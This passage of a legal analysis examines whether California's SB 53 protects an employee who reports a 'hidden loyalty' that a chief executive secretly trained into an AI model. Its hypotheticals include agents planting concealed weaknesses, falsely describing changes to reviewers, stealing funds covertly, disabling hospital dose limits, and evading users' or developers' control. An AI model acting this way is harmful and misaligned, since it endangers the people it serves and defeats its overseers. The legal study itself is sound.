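For the deception incident, what the developer knows matters more than whether the chief executive had authority to give the order. Courts often treat a principal as knowing what its agent knows, a rule called imputation. In *Peregrine Funding v. Sheppard Mullin* (2005), the California Court of Appeal described it as settled that a corporation knows what an officer knows within the scope of the officer's duties. If that rule applied without exceptions, a model could never deceive a company about a loyalty that its chief executive had ordered.

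The court gave exceptions for an officer who lacks authority to bind the company on the matter and for one who is working with outsiders to defraud it. A chief executive could build a hidden loyalty with no outside accomplice, so the second exception may not fit. However, in *Uecker v. Zentil* (2016), the California Court of Appeal quoted a broader version of the second exception from a standard treatise. Under that version, courts ordinarily don't impute an agent's knowledge to the principal when the agent is acting against the principal, because nobody would expect such an agent to keep the principal properly informed.

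This is the adverse-interest exception, and it is narrow. The Ninth Circuit's *4.13 Adverse Interest Exception*, a model instruction for federal juries last updated in August 2026, limits it to agents acting "solely" for their own purposes or a third party's. Under the instruction's comment, the agent must generally "completely abandon the principal's interests". Loewenstein (2013), in *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*, likewise describes conduct "entirely adverse" to the principal.

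The commercial bias order would almost certainly fail this test, because the company gains the extra sales. The political slant might fail too if the executive's candidates favour light regulation of AI. An order to divert money to the executive's own accounts is the easiest to call purely private. An executive who wants help seizing power also has a private aim, although they could claim the company would prosper under the new government.

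Courts may also set the exception aside to protect outsiders. *In re ChinaCast Education Corporation Securities Litigation* (2015) concerned a chief executive who embezzled millions from his company and misled its investors. The Ninth Circuit held that his fraud could count as the company's despite the embezzlement. According to Willamette Law Online's *In re ChinaCast Educ. Corp. Sec. Litig* (2015), the exception generally doesn't apply when an innocent third party relies on the agent's apparent authority. A Harvard Law Review comment, *In re ChinaCast Education Corp. Securities Litigation*, concluded that the ruling effectively eliminated the exception as a defence in one common kind of securities fraud claim.

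*ChinaCast* may help the employee more than it hurts. The court imputed the executive's state of mind to the company so that it couldn't escape responsibility to people he had misled. A company facing a whistleblower would be making the odd claim that it knew what its executive had hidden from it, in order to show that nothing reportable had happened. In *Peregrine Funding*, *Uecker* and *ChinaCast*, the company's opponents asked for imputation.

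The employee also needs this distinction. The employee would want the executive's knowledge to count as the company's when rebutting a claim that the company made a false statement about catastrophic risk in good faith, but not when arguing that the model deceived the company. These positions are compatible if imputation exists to protect outsiders, because the people who read the statement are outsiders and the company is not. If the company insists that the order was its own act, it admits that it built the loyalty on purpose and can hardly claim to have described its safeguards in good faith.

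### Three versions of the order

The result depends heavily on who else knew about the order and who could have stopped it.

| Who gave or approved the order | Did the company authorize the change? | Could the model deceive the company about it? |
|---|---|---|
| The board, knowing all the facts | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| A chief executive, secretly and for private ends | Probably not | Probably |
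| A founder who controls the votes | Depends on how independent the board is | Depends on how independent the board is |

*The board approves.* Under California Corporations Code section 208, a contract that the board authorizes or ratifies binds the corporation. A training run isn't a contract, but a board that can commit the company to a billion-dollar lease can presumably also commit it to a change in its own model. The employee could still argue that the model deceives the security team, but that argument is weak when the team works for a company whose directors chose the deception. It makes little difference if the order is illegal, because the company would still have authorized it.

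However, the directors' approval covers only what they understood. If the executive told them that the training would "improve answers on political topics", they didn't approve a hidden loyalty. If they later learned the truth and kept the model in service, that could ratify the act, because the California Civil Code allows ratification by accepting the benefit of an act "with notice thereof". But ratification can't retroactively validate an unauthorized act if doing so would prejudice third persons without their consent. An employee who had already reported the loyalty could argue that a later vote doesn't remove their protection. They could also point out that their reasonable cause depends on what they knew when they reported.

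The nearest precedent for a chief executive acting secretly for private ends is the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Casey v. U.S. Bank National Association* (2005). According to the complaint, the chief executive, the chief financial officer and others at a company called DFJ Italia diverted more than $36 million of investors' money. The company's bankruptcy trustee sued the banks for helping them. The banks replied that the officers' fraud was the company's own, so the trustee couldn't sue over it.

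Based on the facts in the complaint, the court refused to impute the fraud. The trustee hadn't said who owned the company, who sat on its board or how many other officers it had, so the court couldn't conclude that all the relevant decision-makers had taken part. The trustee also hadn't alleged that the officers dominated the company. The banks might still have proved those things later. The employee has the best case when the AI company is in a similar position, with independent directors and several senior officers who know nothing about the order.

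*A founder controls the votes.* The sole actor doctrine is an exception to the adverse-interest exception. In *Peregrine Funding*, James Hillman and his wife owned the company, and he alone controlled it. He used it in a Ponzi scheme, and the court imputed his fraud to the company. In *Uecker*, two managers had created a company to defraud its investors. The court again imputed the fraud, quoting a Restatement comment that the doctrine "treats principal and agent as one".

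A founder with most of the votes would make the same argument about an AI company, that someone who can replace the whole board has nobody above them to deceive. But Hillman had more than voting control. Outside investors may own much of an AI company, and its directors owe their duties to the company even if the founder chose them. The Restatement's test, as quoted in *Uecker*, is whether the agent "controls the principal's decisionmaking". A founder who had to hide the order because the directors might have blocked it didn't control that decision. The company's argument is strong, though, if the directors approve whatever the founder wants.

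Unfortunately, under the sole actor doctrine, the more power one person has over an AI company, the harder it is to show that a hidden loyalty to that person is unauthorized. A court could use the liberal construction clause to decline to apply the doctrine here, since courts developed the doctrine for disputes over fraud, not for deciding when the public should hear about a dangerous model.

Control is partly a question of fact, so agency law can't fully settle the evasion clause. Suppose the security team tries to stop a coding agent and it carries on because the chief executive wants it to. The company's ordinary means of control have failed, whatever authority the executive had. But a model that has never resisted or misled anyone at the company isn't obviously "evading" anything, even if it has a loyalty that most of the company doesn't know about. (The clause also covers evading a user's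 control, which doesn't depend on who the developer is.)

### xAI's "unauthorized modification"

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. A prompt here is a set of written instructions that the chatbot receives along with the user's question. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its "internal policies and core values".

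An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributed the change in Grok's prompt to an employee. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quoted xAI as saying that its code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented" and that it would add further checks on employees. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

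xAI objected to the change because it had bypassed a review and broken company policy. Neither reason depends on the rank of the person responsible. By the same standard, a secret training run that bypassed review would be unauthorized even if the chief executive had ordered it, and an employee whose company had made a similar statement could cite it against the company. But xAI was talking about an employee and never addressed whether its chief executive, Elon Musk, was bound by the same process. A chief executive may also have the power to change the process or grant exceptions. And xAI was explaining an embarrassing episode to the public, months before SB 53 became law, so the statement has little weight as a legal position.

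The incident also differs from a hidden loyalty trained into a model's weights, because it changed only Grok's prompt. The same change today would not be a weights incident under SB 53, even if a chief executive made it, and whatever harm followed.

### What each incident still requires

Even if the employee persuades a court that the company never authorized the change, the company has no incident to report under the provision on model weights until somebody dies or is injured. The employee must then show that the harm came from the loyalty rather than from a mistake an ordinary model might have made. An order to steal money would rarely qualify, because theft of that kind rarely causes physical injury.

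A deception incident must involve materially increased catastrophic risk, though no one needs to be injured. A politically slanted chatbot would therefore not qualify, even if it deceived every monitor at the company.

The model must also do the deceiving. A chief executive's lie to the board about a training run isn't a deception incident. A coding agent that plants a weakness and then writes a false explanation to get it past the company's reviewers fits the definition much better. An engineer who has seen only the training data can show what somebody wanted the model to do, but not yet that the model "uses deceptive techniques".

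Under SB 53, a model's deception doesn't count as an incident if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. This exception probably applies if the safety team tests whether a model will lie to its overseers and it lies to protect the executive, but not if it lies during routine monitoring. The best evidence of a hidden loyalty might therefore come from a test, where the lie probably wouldn't count as an incident.

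The company has 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, so the deadline depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. If the chief executive's doesn't, the 15 days may not start while only the executive and a few obedient engineers know. But the California Civil Code's *Article 3. Mutual Obligations Of Principals And Third Persons* (2010) treats a principal as having notice of what its agent knows and ought, in good faith and with ordinary care, to pass on. A covered employee's job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so the company may "discover" an incident when that employee does. It would be safer for the employee to tell someone senior who isn't involved, because the company would then find it hard to deny that the 15 days had begun.

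## Whether a loyal model acts without human oversight or escapes its user

An employee who can't show that the chief executive acted without the company's authority may still be able to show a catastrophic risk. This is because the unsupervised-crime clause depends on what humans were doing while the model acted, and the evasion clause covers evading either the model's user or its developer.

The unsupervised-crime clause covers a model's conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The word "no" applies to all three nouns, so any one kind of meaningful involvement takes the conduct outside the clause. The text of the Act that AGORA archived does not define "oversight" or "meaningful".

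### An attack that a human directs

LawAI reads the clause strictly, so that SB 53 doesn't cover the risk of a model committing a cyberattack, murder or theft at a human's direction, "no matter how large the scale". The clause would cover a model that shuts down a city's power on its own initiative, but not one that does so on a terrorist's instructions.

The drafting history supports LawAI's reading, since the July 2025 version had no such condition for cyberattacks and a weaker one for other crimes. The result also makes some sense as policy, because police can arrest a person who uses a model to steal under existing law.

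AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* also shortens the clause to "autonomous" attacks and crimes, and *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* calls it "autonomous crime". But the clause doesn't use that word. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, covered a model "autonomously engaging in" what would be a serious or violent felony, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). SB 53's clause depends instead on what the humans around the model were doing. This is different from autonomy, because someone may be watching every step of a model that could easily act alone, and a model that follows an order may have nobody watching it.

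So LawAI's statement may go further than the clause, which lists oversight, intervention and supervision but not direction. Someone who hires an arsonist and then leaves the country has directed the fire without supervising it. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seem to have used "oversight" in this narrower sense in September 2025. Quoting an international report, they described AI agents that carry out tasks such as online shopping and software development with "little to no human oversight". People ask agents to do those things, so an agent can evidently act on a human's request without human oversight. LawAI's statement is well supported if it means attacks that a human steers while they happen, but less so if it means every attack that a human asked for.

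### Two ways to order a theft

Suppose the chief executive can order the theft in one of two ways. In the first, the agent diverts money only when the executive sends a coded message naming the account and the amount. In the second, the executive has the loyalty trained into the agent once, the agent decides for itself when a transfer will go unnoticed, and the executive learns of each theft afterward from a bank balance.

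The agent that waits for messages has a human supervising every theft, so it probably falls outside the clause. The agent that decides for itself when to steal fits the clause much better, although the executive may get the same money either way. Oddly, the employee's case gets weaker the more closely the executive directs the crime. A chief executive who knew this could insist on approving each transfer, and the employee would then have to rely on section 1102.5.

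The need to show a specific danger makes protection harder to get, because the danger is hardest to specify for the model that is easiest to call unsupervised. The employee has the strongest claim if the order is to train the model to take a particular action against a particular target and then let it act alone. An order to make the model sabotage a named customer's software might fit this description.

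With that kind of evidence, the employee should easily be able to show that a model could carry out an attack alone. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI said in August that its upcoming model Astra had reached a safety threshold for the ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. OpenAI also said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger controls.

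### An instruction given months earlier

A company might argue that even the agent that chooses when to act has human oversight, because the executive chose its goal and had staff train it to pursue that goal. In a sense, this training controls the agent more closely than any message could. But the clause describes a model "engaging in conduct with" no meaningful oversight, which suggests that the oversight has to accompany the conduct. And if training counted as oversight, the clause would cover nothing, because developers train every model.

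The case is harder if the executive leaves the model alone but could watch it and stop it. An alert and an off switch are means of supervision even if the executive never uses the switch, but how meaningful they are probably depends on how fast the model acts. KQED reports that the more than 17,000 automated actions in the Hugging Face intrusion took place in a matter of hours. Even spread over a full day, that would be about one action every five seconds, too fast for a person to review. An executive watching such an attack would have little real oversight of it, but would have plenty over a single enormous transfer that needed their approval.

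### Oversight by the wrongdoer

The employee could also argue that a chief executive's supervision is never "meaningful" when the executive wants the crime to happen, because it doesn't guard against the crime. Elsewhere, the Act requires large developers to plan for models "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and oversight there clearly means a safeguard. The committee's staff also quoted a passage from the governor's working group about oversight mechanisms "designed to ensure their safety".

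This argument, though attractive, would make the condition exclude almost nothing. The clause covers only cyberattacks and serious crimes, so a person who knowingly supervises the conduct will nearly always be a wrongdoer. If a wrongdoer's supervision never counted, the drafters would have had no reason to tighten the condition. "Meaningful" more naturally distinguishes real supervision from nominal supervision, such as clicking "approve" on hundreds of actions without reading them. A court would probably find that an executive who directs each theft meaningfully oversees it.

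The word "meaningful" is more useful to the employee when the overseer is innocent. Suppose a customer's engineer reviews every change a coding agent makes, but the agent hides a flaw in one change and describes that change falsely. The company would say that a human was overseeing the work. The employee could reply that the engineer never had a real chance to oversee the part that mattered. The employee's reading seems right, because otherwise the clause would not cover a model that deceived its reviewers.

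### The user's control

The evasion clause does not require a crime or a lack of human oversight. It covers a model that evades the control of its "frontier developer or user", so evading either one's control is enough. Whether the chief executive's order counts as the company's own act affects only whether the model evades the developer's control.

Suppose an electricity company runs a coding agent. It tells the agent to write secure code, limits what the agent may change and has engineers review the results. The agent plants a weakness for the chief executive of the AI company and conceals it. The electricity company no longer controls what the agent does to its systems, whether the order came from the chief executive, the full board or a rogue engineer.

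So the employee can make this argument even if the board approved the loyalty. The argument also avoids the odd result under the unsupervised-crime clause, because if the executive personally triggers each act of sabotage, that is, if anything, better evidence that the customer isn't in control.

The July 2025 version of the bill already included the words "or user", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's description, and they remained after amendments narrowed much of the rest of the definition. SB 1047's reportable safety incidents had similarly included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A company could point out that evading a user's control is narrower than doing something the user didn't request, and that the legislature could have used SB 1047's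 wider phrase.

The definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention sabotage, but Anthropic's framework under SB 53 covers it. If Anthropic thinks the Act requires this, the evasion clause is the most likely reason. (Companies may also cover more than the Act requires.)

The argument works only if the user is someone other than the company or its chief executive. If the AI company runs the agent on its own accounts, it is both developer and user, and the dispute again depends on whether the executive's order was the company's own. An agent that obeys one user by deceiving another has still evaded the second user's control, even if, as a company might argue, the executive who sent the agent a signal is also a user.

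### Refusals and "loss of control"

One objection is that models routinely refuse users' requests. A chatbot won't explain how to make a nerve agent, and a shop's AI assistant won't discuss competitors' prices. If control means getting what you ask for, every refusal and built-in restriction evades the user's control, and the clause covers ordinary product design.

In practice, the harm threshold excludes trivial cases. LawAI's commentary on the Hugging Face break-in describes a METR test in which a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. The model arguably evaded its user's control, but the incident would fall below the threshold because nobody would expect it to cause mass casualties.

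Because of the threshold, the wide reading would do little damage, but that doesn't make it correct. "Evading" presumably means the same thing whether the harm is large or small. A better answer is that a model that openly refuses isn't evading anyone, because the user knows about the refusal and can find another tool. But a hidden loyalty works only as long as the user doesn't notice it. Restrictions that a developer builds in without telling anyone are closer to evasion, and for those the threshold may be the only thing that keeps the clause within reasonable limits.

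A company has a stronger objection based on the legislature's findings. The findings mention hacking, biological attacks and "loss of control", which match the three clauses. The committee's staff classed loss of control as a malfunction, in which people use a model as intended and it does harm "without the direct control of a human overseer". A hidden loyalty is deliberate, and a human may be closely directing the model that has it. LawAI also describes the evasion clause as covering a model that escapes human control. The July version of the bill required companies to describe how they tested for malfunctions, misuse and evasion of control, and a company would say that a chief executive's secret order is clearly misuse.

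The employee can answer most of this. An order can be misuse by the executive and also cause the model to evade its user. The legislature used "loss of control" in its list of critical safety incidents but different words in the evasion clause, and courts usually assume that different words mean different things. The staff's idea of loss of control was also fairly loose, since their main example did not involve escape. It was a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but drove in circles to collect points.

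A company could say that the words "or user" refer to people who run their own copies of a model. The words might otherwise seem redundant, since a model that escapes all human control has necessarily escaped its developer. Some developers release models for anyone to download, and a person who runs a downloaded copy may be the only one in a position to control it. The drafters knew this, because one duty in the July version applied only "to the extent that the foundation model is controlled by" the developer. But the clause isn't limited to people who run their own copies, and a business that gives a coding agent its instructions and permissions is a user in the ordinary sense.

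The employee's reading fits the wording of the clause better, but the company's fits the findings better. Findings can help a court choose between two meanings of an unclear phrase, but courts are reluctant to use them to narrow a clear one. If the model secretly sabotages a customer, the employee probably has the better argument. The employee's argument is weaker for a chatbot that only gives biased advice, because the person asking still decides what to do with the answer.

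New York may interpret these words before any California court does. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act repeats both clauses. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new state office make rules. If that office explains what "meaningful" or "user" means, a California court wouldn't have to follow the explanation but would probably want to see it.

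### A hospital's software agent

Suppose a hospital group uses a coding agent to maintain the software that limits drug doses on its wards. The group's engineers tell the agent to preserve the limits and approve each change. The chief executive of the AI company that made the agent has had it trained to treat this customer differently. Assume wrong doses could kill or seriously injure more than 50 patients in a single incident.

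| What the agent does | Unsupervised-crime clause | Evasion clause |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly disables the limits when the executive tells it to, while the executive watches and can stop it | Probably not met | Probably met |
| Secretly disables the limits at a moment it chooses | Probably met, if the engineers' misled approval isn't meaningful oversight | Probably met |
| Plants a hidden weakness that a person later uses to disable the limits | Probably not met, because a person carries out the attack | Probably met |
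| Openly refuses the engineers' request to change the limits | Not met | Probably not met |

Even when the agent acts alone, the company could argue that the agent isn't committing a cyberattack, because the hospital gave it permission to edit the software. The employee could rely on murder or assault instead. SB 1047 would have required courts to imagine a human "with the requisite mental state" doing what the model did. SB 53 lacks that phrase, but a court could hardly apply its test without imagining what the human knew. A person who secretly removed the limits, knowing that patients would probably die, could well be guilty of murder.

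The evasion clause avoids that dispute, but the employee has to show that the agent was evading the hospital's control rather than making mistakes. A flaw in the training data may look like bad code that somebody forgot to remove, but examples that teach the agent to describe its changes falsely to the hospital's engineers would be much harder to explain as an accident.

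## Code sabotage, theft and commercial bias against the damage threshold

An employee who can show that a loyal model would evade a customer's control, or commit a crime with nobody overseeing it, must also show that it could do enough harm. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property damage and losses above $1 billion, in a single incident. Orders that mostly threaten money would have to meet the property figure. Under the statute's wording, a court can't combine casualties with property losses, so a risk of 30 deaths and $900 million in losses meets neither threshold.

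The threshold applies to the size of the possible harm, while the word "material" covers its probability. If a sabotage order carries a 2% chance of a $5 billion loss, the expected loss is only $100 million, but the risk can still qualify if a court considers 2% material. A near-certain loss of $900 million can't qualify because it is below the threshold. LawAI similarly complains that a risk of 49 deaths apparently isn't bad enough to report.

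An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a danger would cause this much damage. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy is therefore too pessimistic when she complains, in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove it. But an engineer who finds a planted weakness probably doesn't know what the customer's data is worth, or how long its factories could run without the software.

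### Money, data and other intangible property

The Labor Code chapter adopts several of the Act's definitions by cross-reference, but not its definition of property as "tangible or intangible". A company could argue that the legislature left it out on purpose, so that only physical things count as property when an employee reports a danger.

The argument that the Labor Code chapter covers only physical property is weak. Under both chapters, in the text that AGORA archived, a loss in the value of equity doesn't count as damage to or loss of property. Shares are intangible, so the Labor Code chapter wouldn't need that rule if it covered only physical things. The chapter also lists theft, and a model that steals will usually take money from an account rather than a physical object.

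California law outside SB 53 has slowly come to protect intangible property fairly broadly. The relevant cases concern conversion, the civil wrong of treating someone else's property as one's own. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), the Ninth Circuit was unsure whether an internet domain name could be the subject of a conversion claim, so it asked California's highest court. The Ninth Circuit later concluded that a registered domain name was an interest capable of precise definition.

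The Ninth Circuit went further in *Taylor v. Google, LLC* (2024), where phone users alleged that Google had used up part of their mobile data allowances by sending information in the background without their consent. Under the court's three-part test, a property interest must be capable of precise definition and of exclusive possession or control, and the owner must have a legitimate claim to exclusivity. Mobile data met the test because a phone plan limits it, the carrier meters it and users pay for it. The decision is unpublished and only allowed the claim to proceed, but the test comes from older cases.

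A bank balance should easily count as property, and a customer database or a private piece of source code probably would too. A shop's sales for next month probably wouldn't, because the shop has no exclusive right to its customers. Leaving out lost sales could greatly reduce the damage counted toward the threshold, since they are often a large part of what a software failure costs.

### Share prices

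Suppose sabotage costs a customer $1.6 billion, of which $0.9 billion is a fall in the value of its shares. Only the other $0.7 billion counts, so the incident falls below the damage threshold.

This rule only excludes share losses from the property loss that counts toward the threshold, so an attack that destroys $1.1 billion of data and machinery passes it however far the shares fall. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the rule loosely in September 2025 as an exemption for risks that would result in a loss of equity value. Read literally, that would exempt nearly every attack on a listed company. The Public Press also describes the rule misleadingly, as a limit on what a whistleblower could sue to recover. An employee who has lost their job can still claim damages for that.

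Stealing shares is different from making them less valuable. The California Supreme Court recounts in *Voris v. Lampert* that all three judges on a lower appeals court agreed to let a claim for conversion of stock proceed. If an agent transferred $1.2 billion of a customer's shares to the chief executive, the customer would lose the shares themselves, so the equity rule probably wouldn't apply.

### Lost profits and recovery costs

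In October 2015, natural gas began leaking from a storage site next to Porter Ranch, a suburb of Los Angeles. The leak lasted four months, and about 15,000 people moved out. Restaurants, a day care centre and other local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company for lost income. None of the named businesses claimed property damage. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (Cuéllar, 2019), the state's highest court called these losses "purely economic" and held that the gas company had no duty in negligence law to guard against them.

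A company facing a whistleblower would cite this case to argue that lost profits don't count toward the $1 billion threshold. The employee could reasonably reply that the court was worried about exposing businesses to claims from an endless number of people, and that classifying a risk as catastrophic under SB 53 doesn't by itself make anyone liable. But the case also shows that California judges distinguish lost income from damaged property, and the legislature chose the words "damage to, or loss of, property".

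The drafting history is less clear on this point. The July version of the bill referred to "damage to rights in money or property", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The drafters probably dropped "rights in money" to remove a redundancy, since intangible property already includes money that somebody holds or is owed. But a company could argue that the change narrowed the test. Neither version mentions a business's expected profits.

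The equity rule supports either side. An employee could argue that by excluding one kind of financial loss, the legislature left the others in. The company could answer that a share price is largely an estimate of future profits, so a legislature unwilling to count a fall in share price would be unlikely to want to count lost profits. The company's argument seems better, because a loss has to be a loss of property before it matters whether the rule excludes it.

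Profits that a business loses because somebody destroyed its property are a middle category. If sabotage wrecks a factory's machines, the owner loses the machines and whatever they would have produced. Cuéllar quotes a scholar who observes that negligence law may allow recovery of economic loss that results from another kind of injury. A court could borrow that approach under the liberal construction clause. But SB 53 counts damage to property and doesn't mention the losses that follow from it, so relying on that reading would be risky for an employee.

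Recovery costs are easier to include because repair cost is an ordinary measure of damage. The cost of rebuilding a wiped database or replacing a ruined transformer should count. The cost of checking systems that turn out to be fine is harder to include, as is compensation for customers whose orders arrived late.

### One trigger or 500

Suppose the chief executive uses a coding agent to plant a weakness in the software of 500 firms, and a single signal disables all of that software. Each firm loses $2.5 million, broken down as follows (all figures are invented).

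| Part of the loss | Each firm | All 500 firms | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed data and equipment | $1.0 million | $500 million | Yes |
| Restoring the systems | $0.7 million | $350 million | Probably |
| Lost sales | $0.8 million | $400 million | Doubtful |
| Total | $2.5 million | $1.25 billion | |

The total is well over the threshold, but excluding lost sales leaves $850 million, which is under it. The sabotage would qualify on property loss alone only if lost sales made up less than a fifth of the total.

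Now suppose there is no common signal, and the agent disables one firm in January, another two days later and so on through all 500. The firms still lose $1.25 billion in total, but a company would describe this as 500 incidents of $2.5 million each. The drafters deleted the wording "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have fitted this case well.

The losses probably don't count as one incident just because they all come from one training run. The incident has to involve a model doing one of the listed things, and the company did the training beforehand. The employee has a better argument, which is that the definition concerns a risk. A chief executive who controls 500 separate triggers could use them all on the same afternoon, so the employee can report the risk of that one large incident even if the executive plans to use the triggers one at a time. This argument is weaker if each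 weakness is activated by a different event, such as the end of that customer's contract, because then nobody can activate them all together.

An incident can last a long time. The gas leak went on for months, but the court still called it an "accident" in the singular. The judges weren't interpreting SB 53, but they used the word in its normal sense, for one continuous event with one source. An attack started by a single signal would probably be one incident too, even if it took a week to spread.

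### NotPetya, CrowdStrike and Jaguar Land Rover

Conventional malware has already caused losses on this scale. NotPetya spread around the world in June 2017 after attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The attack resembles the code sabotage order quite closely, since the victims had installed software from a supplier they trusted. NotPetya also made data on infected computers unrecoverable, so a good part of the cost must have been damage to property in the ordinary sense. Even if 80% of the estimate was lost business, $2 billion would remain.

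The CrowdStrike outage is of limited use as an example because much of its cost may not count toward the damage threshold. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the Fortune 500 companies (the largest American companies by revenue), excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. But the computers generally worked again once somebody removed the faulty file, and much of the cost came from cancelled flights and other lost business. If a tenth of the estimated loss was repair work and the rest was lost income, only $540 million would clearly count.

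The same problem arises with the cyberattack that halted Jaguar Land Rover's factories in 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that classifies such events, estimated the cost to Britain at £1.9 billion, mostly from lost production at the company and its suppliers. The total cost of this one attack on one manufacturer therefore exceeded a billion dollars, but the property damage may have been far below that.

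These events help an employee show that the risk is realistic, because a single piece of bad code can cause a loss of this size. But the employee can't compare the headline figures directly with the threshold. The best evidence would show what the planted weakness does. An order to wipe customers' data or make machinery destroy itself is much more likely to qualify than an order to make customers' systems unavailable for a day.

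### Stealing a billion dollars

Theft raises few of the questions about which losses count. Money in an account is property, and its owner has lost exactly what the agent took. In *Taylor*, the Ninth Circuit relied on a California decision that treated the unauthorized transfer of part of a credit balance as conversion. Damages for conversion in California are usually the property's value when the defendant took it, plus interest. If a court used the same measure here, a theft of $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency would still count as a $1.1 billion loss even if the price halved the following week.

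The requirement that the damage come from a single incident is harder to meet. An agent that records its thefts as routine business will usually have to keep them small. It could take $3,000 from each of 400,000 accounts over two years and collect $1.2 billion, and on the company's reading the largest incident would be $3,000. The employee could again point to the risk that the agent will take everything at once, but taking it all at once would expose the theft. That makes it less likely than mass sabotage, which the executive may not mind everyone noticing.

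Whether a theft could meet the damage threshold may depend on the agent's access. If the agent can approve payments of any size for a large bank, a single theft of more than $1 billion is possible. If its limit is $10 million a payment, it would need more than 100 payments, and the employee would have to explain why they form one incident. Payments made in one night probably would count as one incident, but payments spread over several months probably wouldn't, even if they all went to the same account.

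### Why commercial bias usually fails

An assistant that steers people towards its maker's products could cost them far more in total than any plausible theft. If buyers overpaid by $10 on each of 200 million purchases, they would lose $2 billion. But each purchase is a separate decision by a different person at a different time, so it's very hard to call them one incident. The risk argument doesn't help much either, because nobody can set off 200 million purchases at once.

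Competitors might lose more than the buyers. Suppose a rival loses $3 billion in sales because the assistant never recommends it, and its shares fall by $8 billion. The lost sales may not count toward the damage threshold, because they are purely economic loss and the rival never had an exclusive claim to those customers. The fall in the share price doesn't count, so possibly none of the $11 billion in harm qualifies.

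The employee would also have to argue that biased advice counts as listed conduct, probably theft by false pretense. That would require showing that the assistant got money through a lie about something important. "This is the best laptop for you" may be too vague to qualify. A false statement that a rival's laptop had failed its safety tests would be much better evidence.

In an exceptional case, the loss could be large enough. For example, a government agency might ask the assistant to compare bids for a computing contract. If the assistant invents faults in a rival's $1.8 billion bid, and the agency pays the AI company $3 billion for much the same service, the agency loses $1.2 billion through one deception. It would still be disputed whether the assistant acted without meaningful oversight, since officials presumably read its advice before they signed. Unless the computers run something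 like an ambulance service, the employee would also have to explain how overpaying for them endangers anyone's health or safety.

### Danger to "public health or safety"

A billion-dollar theft from a bank's reserves could pass every test discussed so far and still not be reportable under the danger category, which also requires a danger to "the public health or safety".

New York's courts have interpreted almost the same phrase in a way that hurts the employee's case. In *Remba v. Federation Employment & Guidance Service* (1990), an employee claimed that her employer had dismissed her for objecting to fraudulent billing of New York City and refusing to take part in it. The state's whistleblower statute then covered only violations of law that created a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The New York Court of Appeals held, based on the legislative history, that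 fraudulent billing wasn't that kind of violation. It cited earlier decisions on banking fraud and improper purchasing, and added that any further protection would have to come from the legislature.

*Coleman v Services for the Underserved, Inc* (2019), decided by the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, involved an argument closer to the one an AI company's employee might make. Desiree Coleman ran a programme at a nonprofit that provided housing and other services to people who were homeless, poor or disabled. She reported that her supervisor was billing programmes for work nobody had done and materials they hadn't ordered, and the nonprofit dismissed her 17 days later. Coleman argued that the fraud endangered the public because it took money from services that kept vulnerable people safe. The judge dismissed her case, citing "a wealth of caselaw" that financial impropriety wasn't covered.

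So an employee who reports a plan to steal from a hospital group can't count on the argument that hospitals need money to treat patients. Evidence of a more direct threat to patients would help, for instance that the agent is about to empty the account that pays for next week's drugs.

A California court wouldn't have to follow New York, and there is a serious argument that it shouldn't. SB 53 defines the danger it covers, catastrophic risk, partly in terms of property, which New York's statute didn't do. The chapter protecting employees is titled "Whistleblower Protections: Catastrophic Risks in AI Foundation Models", and the legislature repeated the equity rule inside it, which suggests it thought financial losses were relevant to what employees report. One of the legislature's findings links critical safety incidents to "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and those incidents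 include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which can be purely financial. Senator Wiener's statement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis described the protection without mentioning public health or safety.

The company would answer that the property figure still applies to other cases, such as disasters that destroy property and also endanger people. The drafters added the words "public health or safety" to a bill that already counted financial loss, so they must have meant the words to limit something. The company's reading seems better. If the danger is only financial, the employee would probably lose, though a court that gave real weight to the liberal construction clause could decide otherwise.

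However, the wording does not require the danger to people to reach the casualty threshold too. Suppose three of the 500 sabotaged firms are hospitals, and the attack would put about ten patients at serious risk. The other firms' losses take the property damage over $1 billion, which makes the risk catastrophic, and the danger to the patients is a danger to public health resulting from that risk. The New York cases are compatible with this reading. *Coleman* quotes an earlier ruling that financial wrongdoing can be covered if it "concomitantly" creates a danger to health and safety, and LawAI notes that New York's protections cover significant harm to even one person. An employee reporting code sabotage should therefore find out which customers run hospitals, water systems or power networks, even if other customers would suffer most of the financial losses.

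The results below assume that the model's conduct is on the list and that the employee can describe the danger specifically enough.

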